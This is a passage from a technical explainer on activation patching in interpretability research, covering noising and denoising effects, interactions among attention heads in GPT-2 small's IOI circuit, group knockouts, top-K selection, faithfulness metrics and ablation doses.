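Both effects are positive for a component that helps. A positive interaction means the component contributes more to the right answer when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and a negative one means it contributes less. A researcher who has patched every component in both directions can calculate all the interactions without more runs. The formula only works when both values come from real prompts. Mean patching inserts an average that no single prompt produces, so it has no matching denoised run.

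The constructed example with channels A, B and C shows how a sign can change. Suppose these three channels carry the whole difference between the two prompts. Denoising A alone has an effect of +2. In the clean run the total is −1, and corrupting A raises it to +1, so A's noising effect is −2. The difference between the two effects, −4, is the interaction between A and B, which is the coefficient of the product ab. The same interaction changes B's effect from +1.5 under denoising to −2.5 under noising, while C's effect is −0.5 in both directions. Denoising therefore ranks the channels A, B, C, and noising ranks them C, A, B. C's own response is strongly curved, but C has no interaction because that curve doesn't depend on the other channels.

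The AND and OR circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda use to compare the two directions are special cases. If a working circuit adds 1 to the output, each input to an AND circuit has an interaction of +1, and each input to an OR circuit has an interaction of −1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the adder, in which each input contributes separately, and proves that either direction finds all of an adder's inputs. AND and OR circuits explain how an effect can vanish in one direction, but not how its sign can reverse. A reversal requires a component that helps in one setting and harms in the other, as A and B do.

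### The same name for different effects

Researchers in causal inference use some of these terms differently. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Judea Pearl discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. To define the natural indirect effect, he withholds the drug but gives each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug. If "no drug" is the corrupted input and "drug" the clean one, this is denoising, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the resulting effect *pure*. Their *natural* effect, which comes from noising, is Pearl's indirect effect for the change from drug to no drug, with the sign reversed.

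The vocabulary of Vaidyanathan and colleagues is closer to that of VanderWeele (2013), whose *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* splits the usual indirect effect into a pure part and an interaction. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Sander Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" and a "total indirect effect" in 1992, and Pearl later renamed the first "natural". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes a pure natural indirect effect from a total natural one. The terms "denoising effect" and "noising effect" avoid confusion over these overlapping names.

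### Why every component has a bypass

The residual stream is the running sum passed between layers. When a researcher replaces the output of one head, later layers still receive everything that earlier layers added to the stream, as well as the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the component's bypass. An MLP also has a bypass, because the stream continues around it.

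Later layers receive the sum of the component's output and its bypass, and apply nonlinear operations to it, such as softmax, normalisation and activation functions. The effect of changing one part can therefore depend on the other.

Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in its bypass. The four runs then place the residual stream at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Denoising measures the change in the output along one side, where the bypass is corrupted, and noising measures it along the opposite side, where the bypass is clean. The two effects are equal if the slope is the same along both sides. Otherwise they differ by the accumulated change in slope from one side to the other:

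interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × largest curvature in the parallelogram

H̄ is the Hessian of the output measure with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram. The curvature error of attribution patching, ½ δᵀHδ, has the component's own displacement on both sides of the Hessian. The interaction has the component's displacement on one side and the bypass's on the other, so an exact patch removes the curvature error but not the interaction.

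The interaction is zero if either displacement is zero, or if the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add. The effects add when the response is linear, and also when it is the sum of a function of the component and a function of the bypass, even if both functions are curved. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so two large displacements produce no interaction if the output has no mixed curvature along them.

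### How far the rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched attention heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, using exact patches rather than gradient estimates. They averaged each head's noising and denoising effects separately over the prompts, ranked the heads by each average, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when the rankings match and near 0 when they are unrelated. They report results for four tasks, with two kinds of corruption for IOI.

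| Task | Corruption | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changed from singular to plural | 0.989 |
| IOI | The names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A closely similar prompt | 0.826 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of the year replaced by 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI | All the names replaced by other names | 0.509 |

They conclude that the rankings agree best when the two prompts are similar in meaning, because similar prompts give small displacements and therefore small interactions. The two IOI results are the best evidence, since only the corruption changes between them. Comparisons between tasks are weaker evidence because the researchers chose each task's model to match earlier work on that task.

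Similarity of the text alone can't explain how much the direction of the patch matters. The greater-than prompts differ only in two digits of one year, yet ρ is about 0.5. A small edit to the text can move the activations a long way, or in directions where the output curves sharply. Researchers therefore need to measure whether direction matters for their prompts.

### Which heads each direction misses

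The IOI task shows what a correlation of about 0.5 means for individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts in GPT-2 small. Each corrupted prompt had the same template as its clean prompt, but every name was replaced and no name appeared twice.

The table lists 11 of the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads together detect that a name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. The ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

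| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 (3) | −0.443 | +0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
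| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | −0.142 (139) | +0.322 | +0.181 (14) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but a negative interaction cancels nearly all of it:

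+2.575 − 2.281 = +0.294

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, where neither of the two names appears. Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run then gives about 2.6, and corrupting it in the clean run leaves about 3.2. Either the head or the rest of the model can produce most of the preference for the right name without the other's clean activations. If the two contributions were additive, the clean run would reach about 5.8 instead of 3.5.

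Head 9.6 changes sign as well as rank. It appears to be the second most helpful head under denoising but one of the three most harmful under noising. The sign may change because corrupting a name mover also changes what later heads receive. Those heads may more than compensate for the loss, for example because the negative name movers have less to counteract. The change in sign therefore doesn't show that 9.6 writes the wrong name when the prompt is clean. Ranking by absolute size would move 9.6 up to ninth place under noising, but a researcher would still label it harmful.

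Steering heads show the opposite pattern. Head 8.6 ranks first under noising and 133rd under denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition have nothing to detect. That is probably only part of the reason, because denoising inserts a head's stored clean output, which already reflects the detection. But the rest of the model still has to use that output, and a name mover steered to the right position in the corrupted prompt would read a different name there instead of "Mary". Name movers do well under denoising because their clean output already contains the answer.

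Keeping the top 26 heads from each ranking would recover 19 of the 26 circuit heads with noising and 14 with denoising. Denoising would miss eight of the nine heads that detect repetition, along with S-inhibition head 8.6. Noising would keep all of these but miss name mover 9.6 and three of the heads labelled as backups. Of the four backups that behave most like name movers, noising leaves only 9.0 out of the top 26 and places the others at ranks 15, 20 and 21, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues stress that it ranks backups too low. Both rankings also miss three heads with negative effects because they sort helpful heads first.

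The averages are precise, with a 95% interval of ±0.037 around the mean effect of noising head 9.9. But the effect varies much more from prompt to prompt. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 across prompts, twice the mean, so noising head 9.9 probably raises the logit difference on many prompts and lowers it on others. An estimate from a handful of prompts could have the wrong sign even for a head whose average effect is well established.

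### Should researchers try to remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against treating the denoising effect as the component's true effect and the interaction as contamination, partly because of a similar argument in medicine. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) contrasts two kinds of damage that lead to disease. Radiation can permanently damage the gonads, which leads to infertility even after exposure ends. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, but in the paper's simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, and leads to cancer only if the reflux continues. In the second case, the inflammation has no effect without continued reflux, so the whole effect is an interaction, and subtracting it would remove the mechanism.

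The same applies to head 5.5, whose denoising effect is almost zero. It contributes when the rest of the model is in a state to use its output, and this dependence is part of how the circuit works. The pure effect also depends on context, because the rest of the model runs on a particular corrupted prompt.

Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction but can hide components. When the researchers used swapped names, the two rankings nearly matched, but noising would then have left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when all the names are replaced. If the swap exchanges the names throughout the sentence, the pattern of repetition stays the same, so heads that detect it would change little. The two directions can therefore agree even when the prompts don't reveal every relevant component.

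Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose distinguishing components' roles by the signs of their effects. A positive denoising effect with a negative interaction suggests that other components can perform the same function. A denoising effect near zero with a positive interaction suggests a head that depends on the rest of the circuit. A negative denoising effect with a positive interaction suggests a harmful head whose effect the model partly offsets. In GPT-2 small, these patterns mostly match the roles that Wang and colleagues had found independently.

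That match is encouraging, but GPT-2 small is a favourable case because its IOI heads form groups with unusually distinct jobs, which earlier researchers had identified by knocking out whole groups of heads. In a model where many components share a function, one interaction score would mix several relationships. The signs are ambiguous even in GPT-2 small. Backup head 9.7 has a positive interaction (+0.181), unlike the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had described it as writing against the name it attends to. Two heads can also have the same sign for different reasons, and only patching them together can reveal this.

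Standard benchmarks may not expose these problems. Some of them use Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights so that researchers know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find very little interaction in these models and attribute this to the models' piecewise linear structure, though such a structure guarantees zero interaction only if the response has no kink within the parallelogram. Ranking components correctly in a compiled model is therefore hardly a test of how a method handles the disagreement seen in GPT-2.

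Larger noising effects also appear outside GPT-2. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports exact patching on 71 pairs of prompts. The attention block in layer 24 ranked first in both directions, but its noising score, about 0.56, was much higher than its denoising score. The attention block in layer 21 showed the same asymmetry. The paper describes these blocks as more necessary than sufficient. If the two scores use the same scale, their difference is a positive interaction.

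### Patching and ablation can disagree without any interaction

Researchers sometimes test whether a component is necessary by removing it entirely, rather than by patching in a value from another prompt, and call it necessary if the behaviour fails. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and removal depend on different quantities, even in a model with no interactions.

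In this idealised model, each component makes a separate contribution to a decision score. The model chooses answer A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Let c_A and c_B be one component's contributions on two prompts with those right answers. On prompt B:

change from patching = c_A − c_B

change from removal = −c_B

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its contribution differs between the prompts, while the effect of removing it depends only on the contribution's value on the prompt being tested, so either effect can be large when the other is small.

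Khemais illustrates this with three redundant components, each contributing +1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B. With a constant of +0.5 added, the score is 3.5 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B.

| Intervention on prompt B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | B |
| Patch any one component | +0.5 | A |
| Remove any one component | −0.5 | B |
| Remove all three | +0.5 | A |

Patching any one component is enough to change the answer, but removing any one does not change it. A researcher would conclude that every component is decisive if they only patched, or that none matters if they only removed components one at a time.

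In the same example, copying one component's value from prompt B into prompt A lowers the score from 3.5 to 2. The interaction is zero, and this change of 1.5 is exactly the size of the change in the other direction. The patch still flips the answer only on prompt B, because the two prompts start at different distances from the boundary. Counting flipped answers can therefore make the two directions seem to disagree when their effects are equal in size.

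Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. A marker indicated whether the displayed key was real or scrambled. Patching the output of the first-layer MLP gave a median recovery of 1.043 and changed the answer in 85% of cases. After Khemais edited the weights to remove the relevant directions from the same MLP, the model still answered correctly 57% of the time on the type of prompt that had received the patch. The MLP was therefore not strictly necessary, but the edit lowered accuracy substantially, since Khemais only analysed networks that were at least 95% accurate beforehand.

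The theorem is exact only if components contribute separately. Khemais tested this assumption by removing single components and groups of components in five small trained networks, for a total of 39 removals. The larger the measured interaction, the less often the idealised model predicted the edited network's answer (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 tests showed an apparent cut-off between good and bad predictions, but it disappeared when Khemais added the other 25. A measured interaction can therefore indicate that the idealised model is becoming unreliable, but no threshold at which it fails has been established.

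## What happens to the effect when more channels are patched together?

Researchers usually score components one at a time, then draw conclusions about groups of them, such as the top ten heads or a whole circuit. If components contributed independently, the effect of a group would be the sum of its members' single effects. But replacing one component can change what the others do, so the sum can be too large, too small, or have the wrong sign. Most measurements of these interactions come from attention heads, although the same algebra applies to channels.

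### Counting the interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the effect of noising two components, A and B, into three parts. Each run's name again stands for its logit difference:

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

cross-interaction = (A noised) + (B noised) − (both noised) − clean

The cross-interaction, unlike the single-component interaction, measures how much a component's effect changes when the researcher noises one specific other component. Noising A adds the cross-interaction to B's effect, and noising B adds the same amount to A's effect. Noising either component therefore raises the other's effect if the cross-interaction is positive and lowers it if the cross-interaction is negative.

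On the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated MLPs 1 and 2 in GPT-2 small by replacing each one's output with its average over prompts in which the first year ends in 01. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the model's preference for later years over earlier ones by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. These two effects add up to 0.891, but ablating both MLPs lowered the preference by 1.107, so the cross-interaction is +0.216. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the two MLPs overlap in function and that each matters more when the other is missing.

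With three components there are three pairs, plus a term for whatever the single effects and the pairs leave unexplained. For a set of any size:

effect of the set = sum of the single effects + sum of the cross-interactions of every subset with two or more members

A set of K components has 2^K − K − 1 such subsets.

| K | Pairs | All interaction terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
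| 26 | 325 | 67,108,837 |
| 144 | 10,296 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

This decomposition is an identity, so it holds for every network and predicts nothing by itself. It would be a practical way to predict the effect of patching a set of channels if the terms involving three or more channels were negligible, but that has to be checked in each case. Measuring the effect of one chosen set is much easier because it takes only one patched run per prompt.

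Averaging over contexts can give a single number per component. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) discuss this for paths through a network in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. With k paths, fully describing one path's effect requires patching it in 2^(k−1) contexts, one for each combination of the other paths being patched or not. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its contributors, is an average over such contexts. For a pair of components, it splits the cross-interaction equally between them. MLP 1 then gets 0.482 and MLP 2 gets 0.625, which add up to the joint effect of 1.107. But averaging can hide the fact that a component helps in one context and harms in another.

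### Knocking out whole groups of heads

Such a reversal occurs in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also noised whole groups of heads, using the same 1,000 prompt pairs as for single heads.

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head does less damage than noising the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. A few unusual prompts therefore can't explain the difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Claudia Shi and colleagues observed something related in 2024 when they removed edges instead of heads.

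Noising the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised, so these heads help in the first case and do harm in the second. The cross-interaction between these heads and the circuit is −2.52. Averaging the two effects of the outside heads would give only +0.18, and a reader might conclude that they hardly matter.

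If the clean logit difference was near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, noising the circuit left it at about −1.2, so the model favoured the wrong name. Noising the other heads as well brought it back to about −0.1, or almost no preference, which is roughly what we would expect when every head's output comes from a prompt that contains neither name. The group knockout doesn't identify which of the 118 heads push towards the wrong name.

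The single noising effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for the circuit's 26 members add up to 5.66, about a fifth more than the circuit's joint effect of 4.75. The difference of −0.91 is the sum of 67 million interaction terms, and it is this small because large terms of opposite sign cancel.

Some of the negative terms come from heads that work in sequence. Once one step in the chain has been disrupted, disrupting another does less additional damage. All 36 cross-interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the repetition-detecting heads that feed them are negative, and they sum to −3.49. For example, heads 8.6 and 5.5 have single effects of 1.21 and 1.08, but noising both has an effect of about 1.79, not 2.30.

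The eight cross-interactions between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are all positive and sum to +2.62. The negative name movers do much of their harm only when the S-inhibition heads are working. Noising head 8.6, for example, shrinks the effect of head 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. A positive cross-interaction can therefore mean either that two components back each other up, as the MLPs do, or that a harmful component depends on a helpful one.

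How well the single effects predict the joint effect will then depend on which heads are in the set. A set of S-inhibition and repetition-detecting heads would include the 36 negative terms but not the eight positive ones that offset them in the full circuit.

### Heads that change sign

Noising the three name movers together changes the ranking of the remaining heads. The table gives the effect of noising each head in the intact model and with the name movers already noised.

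| Head | Role | Intact model | Name movers noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 |

Heads 10.7 and 11.2 harm the task in the intact model, where they rank 144th and 141st of 144, so no short list of helpful heads would include them. Once the name movers are noised, both heads help the task, and a researcher would find them among the heads worth adding.

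The reversal at head 10.7 may occur because the head responds to what earlier heads have done. Liu and colleagues describe heads of this kind as suppressing the token the model is about to predict. When the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the head may suppress the other name instead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the reversal, which Wang and colleagues had also seen, but don't test this explanation.

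Testing one pair of heads may not be enough to detect a reversal like head 11.2's. Noising 9.9, the main name mover and the strongest head in the circuit, changes the effect of head 11.2 by only 0.008, but noising all three name movers changes it by 0.596. The rest of the change must come from head 11.2's pairings with the other two name movers or from interactions among three or more heads.

The label "backup" is also a poor predictor of how a head behaves in a group. Head 10.10 behaves much like a name mover, but its noising effect barely changes when the name movers are removed. After the same removal, the effect of head 10.2, which splits its attention between the two names, grows to about six times its original size.

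The MLPs in the greater-than task show a milder mismatch between roles and interactions. Earlier researchers had described the first four MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 doesn't rely on MLP 1. A pure chain should give only negative cross-interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values for four of the six pairs, but positive values for MLP 2 paired with MLP 1 and with MLP 3. The chain description therefore leaves out some overlap in function, which noising the MLPs one at a time would not have revealed.

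### Reading a top-K curve

A top-K curve shows how the joint effect changes as more channels are patched together. The researcher ranks the channels by their single effects, patches the top one, then the top two together, and so on, and plots the joint effect against K. Each point needs its own patched run because the joint effect can differ from the sum of the single effects.

If the components don't interact and are ranked from most helpful to most harmful, the curve rises while the added components have positive effects and falls once their effects become negative. A rise followed by a fall is therefore not enough to show that the components interfere with one another. A better test is to plot the running total of the single effects on the same axes. The gap between the two lines at each K is the sum of all the interactions among the K patched components.

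The position of the peak also depends on the ranking rule. In the three-channel example, the same network's behaviour would seem to depend on one channel under one rule and on two under another.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) examines a network that reconstructs speech from electrode recordings of one person's brain. The person spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently or only imagined saying them. The network has a convolutional layer with 64 channels, followed by recurrent layers that combine information over time. Maghsoudi and Mishra copied activations between recordings of the same sentence in different modes, then measured the correlation between the predicted sound spectrum and the true one.

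No single neuron had a large effect. As more neurons were patched together, starting with those that had the largest average effect individually, the correlation generally rose at first and then fell. Copying activations from spoken into mouthed or imagined speech gave the largest gains, while copying into spoken speech gave little or none. The paper concludes that the transfer depends on a limited set of neurons and that adding others causes interference.

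This is possible, but a ranking that ends with harmful neurons would produce the same shape without any interference. Their curves don't include the running total of single effects, which could separate the two explanations. The curves also show each gain relative to K = 1, so a point above zero means that the set did better than the top neuron, which is not the same as doing better than no patch.

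Where patching the convolutional layer helped, its curve peaked at a larger K than those of the recurrent layers. Maghsoudi and Mishra take this to mean that the convolutional layer spreads the relevant information over more channels. The larger K is evidence about this particular ranking, which hides a lot of variation between sentences. When they copied spoken activations into imagined speech, they counted 108 different convolutional channels that were the single best choice for at least one of 200 sentences. The five channels that were most often best accounted for only 13.5% of the sentences. The most consistent case was the recurrent output when they copied from spoken into mouthed speech, where 69 channels were best for at least one sentence and the top five covered 35% of sentences. An average ranking can therefore put channels near the top that do little for many individual sentences.

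(The count of 108 is hard to reconcile with a layer of 64 channels, so the single-neuron tests may have used a different version of the layer, or the count may be wrong.)

Patching larger blocks of channels gives clearer evidence of interactions. Maghsoudi and Mishra divided the 64 convolutional channels into four blocks of 16 and patched one block at a time.

| Patch | One block | All four blocks |
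|---|---|---|
| Spoken activations into imagined speech | 0.503 to 0.659 | 0.954 |
| Imagined activations into spoken speech | 0.932 to 0.940 | 0.177 |

The later layers receive only the output of this layer, so patching all four blocks should give the same result as running the other recording. If all the tests used the same sentences and targets, the unpatched scores must be 0.954 for spoken speech and 0.177 for imagined speech. Maghsoudi and Mishra list unpatched scores of 0.752 and 0.725, which presumably come from different data or a different calculation.

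Corrupting any one block of a spoken run lowers the correlation by at most 0.022 from its baseline of 0.954. Corrupting all four together lowers it to the other baseline, 0.177. This loss of 0.777 is about ten times the sum of the separate losses. When the patching runs in the other direction, the four separate gains add up to twice the joint gain. The blocks seem to be redundant, like the inputs to an OR circuit. Part of the mismatch between separate and joint effects may also come from the measure, since a correlation can't exceed 1.

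### Choosing the set jointly

Many studies choose a set of components by combining those that score best individually. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this to find heads that lead models answering questions about medical images to follow a misleading sentence over the image. They kept a head if removing it alone reduced this error by more than one threshold and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by less than another. Removing the chosen heads together reduced how often the models followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points across their experiments.

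That joint test is good evidence that the chosen set matters, but the selection rule would exclude a head that becomes important only after others are removed, as head 11.2 does. Zhu and colleagues justify removing single heads partly by arguing that the remaining heads do not compensate. This is correct for heads in the same layer, which receive the same input as before. Heads in later layers receive a changed input, and in GPT-2 small some of them do compensate.

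Greedy selection starts with the best component and then repeatedly adds whichever one most improves the score of the set so far. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) tested this in Pythia-410M. The prompts contained 200 letters, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, followed by a request to choose between "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The researchers wanted to find heads that carry the effect of the letter counts to the model's choice.

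They scored each set of heads in two ways. *Removal* is the share of the count effect that disappears when they set the heads' outputs to zero. *Recovery* is how closely they reproduce the effect when they replace the outputs with averages from the other count. Each score has a maximum of 1, and overshooting the target lowers recovery. They shortlisted 48 of the 384 heads, then greedily added up to 12 of those 48 to a set. The greedy stage scores at most 510 sets, compared with about 70 billion possible sets of 12.

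The table gives the sum of the two scores for sets of equal size. "Direct contribution" ranks heads by how much their own outputs shift the logit difference between the two words. "Single patch" ranks them by the recovery from patching each head alone in one direction.

| Order of the letters | K | Greedy | Direct contribution | Single patch | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.880 | 1.865 | 0.451 |
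| Alternating | 3 | 1.830 | 1.765 | 1.695 | 0.614 |
| Random | about 7 | 1.689 | 1.611 | 1.520 | 0.488 |
| Cs first | 12 | 1.414 | 1.352 | 1.285 | 0.523 |

Greedy selection has the highest score in every row, apart from a tie at K = 1. Its lead over single patching is only 0.015 at K = 1, where there are no other selected heads to interact with. For the larger sets, the lead is between 0.129 and 0.169, as expected if interactions matter. However, Li and colleagues point out that the greedy search optimised the same two scores that the table uses, whereas the single-patch ranking used only half of one of them. A fair test would rank single heads by the full score, take the top K from the same pool of 48, and evaluate them together. They haven't run that test, so the benefit of greedy search itself is still unknown.

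For the three larger sets, greedy selection gained 0.083 to 0.111 in recovery over the simpler ranking by direct contribution, but lost 0.018 to 0.049 in removal.

Scores for single heads can still predict the effect of a set fairly well. Li and colleagues drew 500 sets of heads for each letter order and compared the sum of the heads' direct contributions with the measured effect of the whole set. The correlations were 0.84 to 0.92 for ablation and 0.76 to 0.88 for patching. These correlations are strong, but they would not reveal whether the sums were consistently too large. The researchers intervened only at the last token of the prompt, where a head can affect later layers only through that position. Interactions may be larger when a patch covers the whole prompt, as in the IOI knockouts.

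The same study provides some of the clearest evidence that enlarging a set can make it worse. Li and colleagues took pools of eight heads and scored all 256 subsets of each. Depending on the letter order, between 17% and 31% of all possible one-head additions lowered the combined score by more than 0.001. In other cases, adding several heads together improved the score even though the separate changes from adding each head added up to a loss. In the most extreme case, the separate changes totaled −5.8 times the joint gain. The ratio may be this large because the joint gain was very small, but the opposite signs show that the single additions gave the wrong direction for the joint effect.

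These results also mean that a theoretical guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score (about 63% when γ = 1) if adding a component never lowers the score and the separate gains always add up to at least γ times the joint gain. Li and colleagues' measured scores violate both conditions. Greedy selection still came within 0.043 of the best subset's score in every pool of eight, but this doesn't show how well it does in the full pool of 48.

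Testing several ranking rules at several values of K on the same components would directly show whether the best rule changes with K. Li and colleagues set up such a comparison for attention heads, with five ranking rules, K = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12, and all four letter orders. At K = 8, greedy selection beat direct contribution by 0.006 to 0.039 on the average of removal and recovery. Only the random order had enough distinct prompts for a confidence interval, which ran from 0.015 to 0.065. We can't tell from a lead at one size whether the order of the two rules would reverse at another, and results for heads may not carry over to single channels.

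### Scoring circuits of different sizes

Testing a whole circuit also involves patching many components at once. The researcher replaces everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the behaviour survives. A circuit that preserves the behaviour is called faithful. In one such test of the IOI circuit, noising the 118 heads outside it lowered the logit difference by 1.44, about 40% of its clean value of 3.56.

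Wang and colleagues had reported a gap of only 0.46, or 13%, for the same 26-head circuit. Their gap measures something different because they replaced the heads outside the circuit with average activations, instead of values from one corrupted prompt, and specified the token positions at which each head belonged to the circuit.

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly small changes in how researchers ablate a network can change a circuit's faithfulness score substantially. These changes include using different replacement values, or ablating the edges between components instead of whole components. In their view, the score reflects the ablation method as well as the circuit, so scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

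Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested four fixed sets of heads with eight combinations of ablation and patching methods. Each set's lowest removal score was between 0.52 and 0.81, below the target of 0.85. All the scores were positive, so the sets mattered under every method, but whether a set met the target could depend on the method. The pairs of MLPs in the greater-than task were more stable. All six cross-interactions kept their sign when Vaidyanathan and colleagues switched from average values to values from a corrupted prompt, although one positive interaction fell from 0.134 to 0.087.

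A score at a single K can also favour a method that happens to do well at that size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced by Aaron Mueller and colleagues in 2025, therefore scores circuits at many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the model to the whole model. At each size, faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the complete model. The benchmark reports the area under the resulting curve, which is larger for methods that find helpful components early. It also reports the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for methods that reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

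The difference matters when a model contains harmful components. A circuit that omits the negative name movers might reach a faithfulness of 1.3, which raises the area under the curve but counts as an error of 0.3 in the other measure. Both areas average over circuit sizes, so two methods can have equal areas even if one is better for small circuits and the other for large ones. A claim about the top ten channels therefore requires the faithfulness at K = 10 as well as the area.

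## How does the effect change when the same channel is moved further?

A standard patch replaces a channel's value completely, so it measures the effect at only one dose, t = 1. Moving the value part of the way to its replacement (t < 1) or past it (t > 1) shows how the effect changes with dose. Dose also matters in ablation, which overwrites a component's value with something meant to be neutral, because different ablation methods move the same channel by different amounts and studies rarely report how far.

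### Every replacement value is a dose

Suppose a channel has the value a on one prompt and a′ on its partner. Overwriting a with any value v is then a patch with the dose

t(v) = (v − a) / (a′ − a)

Ahmad and colleagues use this relation to place the common ablation methods on one scale. They write the dose as λ = 1 − 2t, so λ = 1 is no change, λ = 0 is the midpoint between the two prompts, and λ = −1 is a full swap. All doses below are in t.

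As an example, take a neuron with the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one.

| Replacement | New value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap | the partner's | 1 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean over equal numbers of true and false statements | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean over a set that is three-quarters true | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
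| Resampling, donor is a similar true statement | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampling, donor is a similar false statement | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation moves the neuron's value on the true statement past its value on the false one, and moves its value on the false statement further from its value on the true one. It would set the neuron to the midpoint of the two values only if they were centred on zero. With mean ablation, the size of the change depends on which prompts are averaged.

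Resample ablation replaces a neuron's value with its value on a randomly drawn prompt. If the prompts come from a balanced pool of similar ones, the dose is close to a coin flip between no change and a full swap. An exact coin flip would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and Ahmad and colleagues measured variances that correspond to standard deviations of 0.58 to 0.79. If the prompts are unrelated text, the average dose depends on the neuron's usual value in that text. When that value is near zero, the method amounts to zero ablation with added noise.

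Even a balanced mean gives some pairs an extreme dose, because the formula divides by the difference between the two prompts' values. If another pair has the values 4.1 and 3.9, replacing both with 3 gives doses of 5.5 and −4.5. The most extreme pair that Ahmad and colleagues found had doses of about 3.05 and −2.05. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of the name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 had a median dose of about 0.5, but the dose fell outside 0 to 1 for 40% of pairs at head 9.6 and 8% at head 9.9.

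A dose outside that range can still give the neuron an ordinary value. In the example, 3 is the neuron's average and may be one of its most common values. The dose is extreme only because this pair differs so little. To tell whether a patch is unnatural, researchers therefore need to compare the new value with the neuron's values on many prompts.

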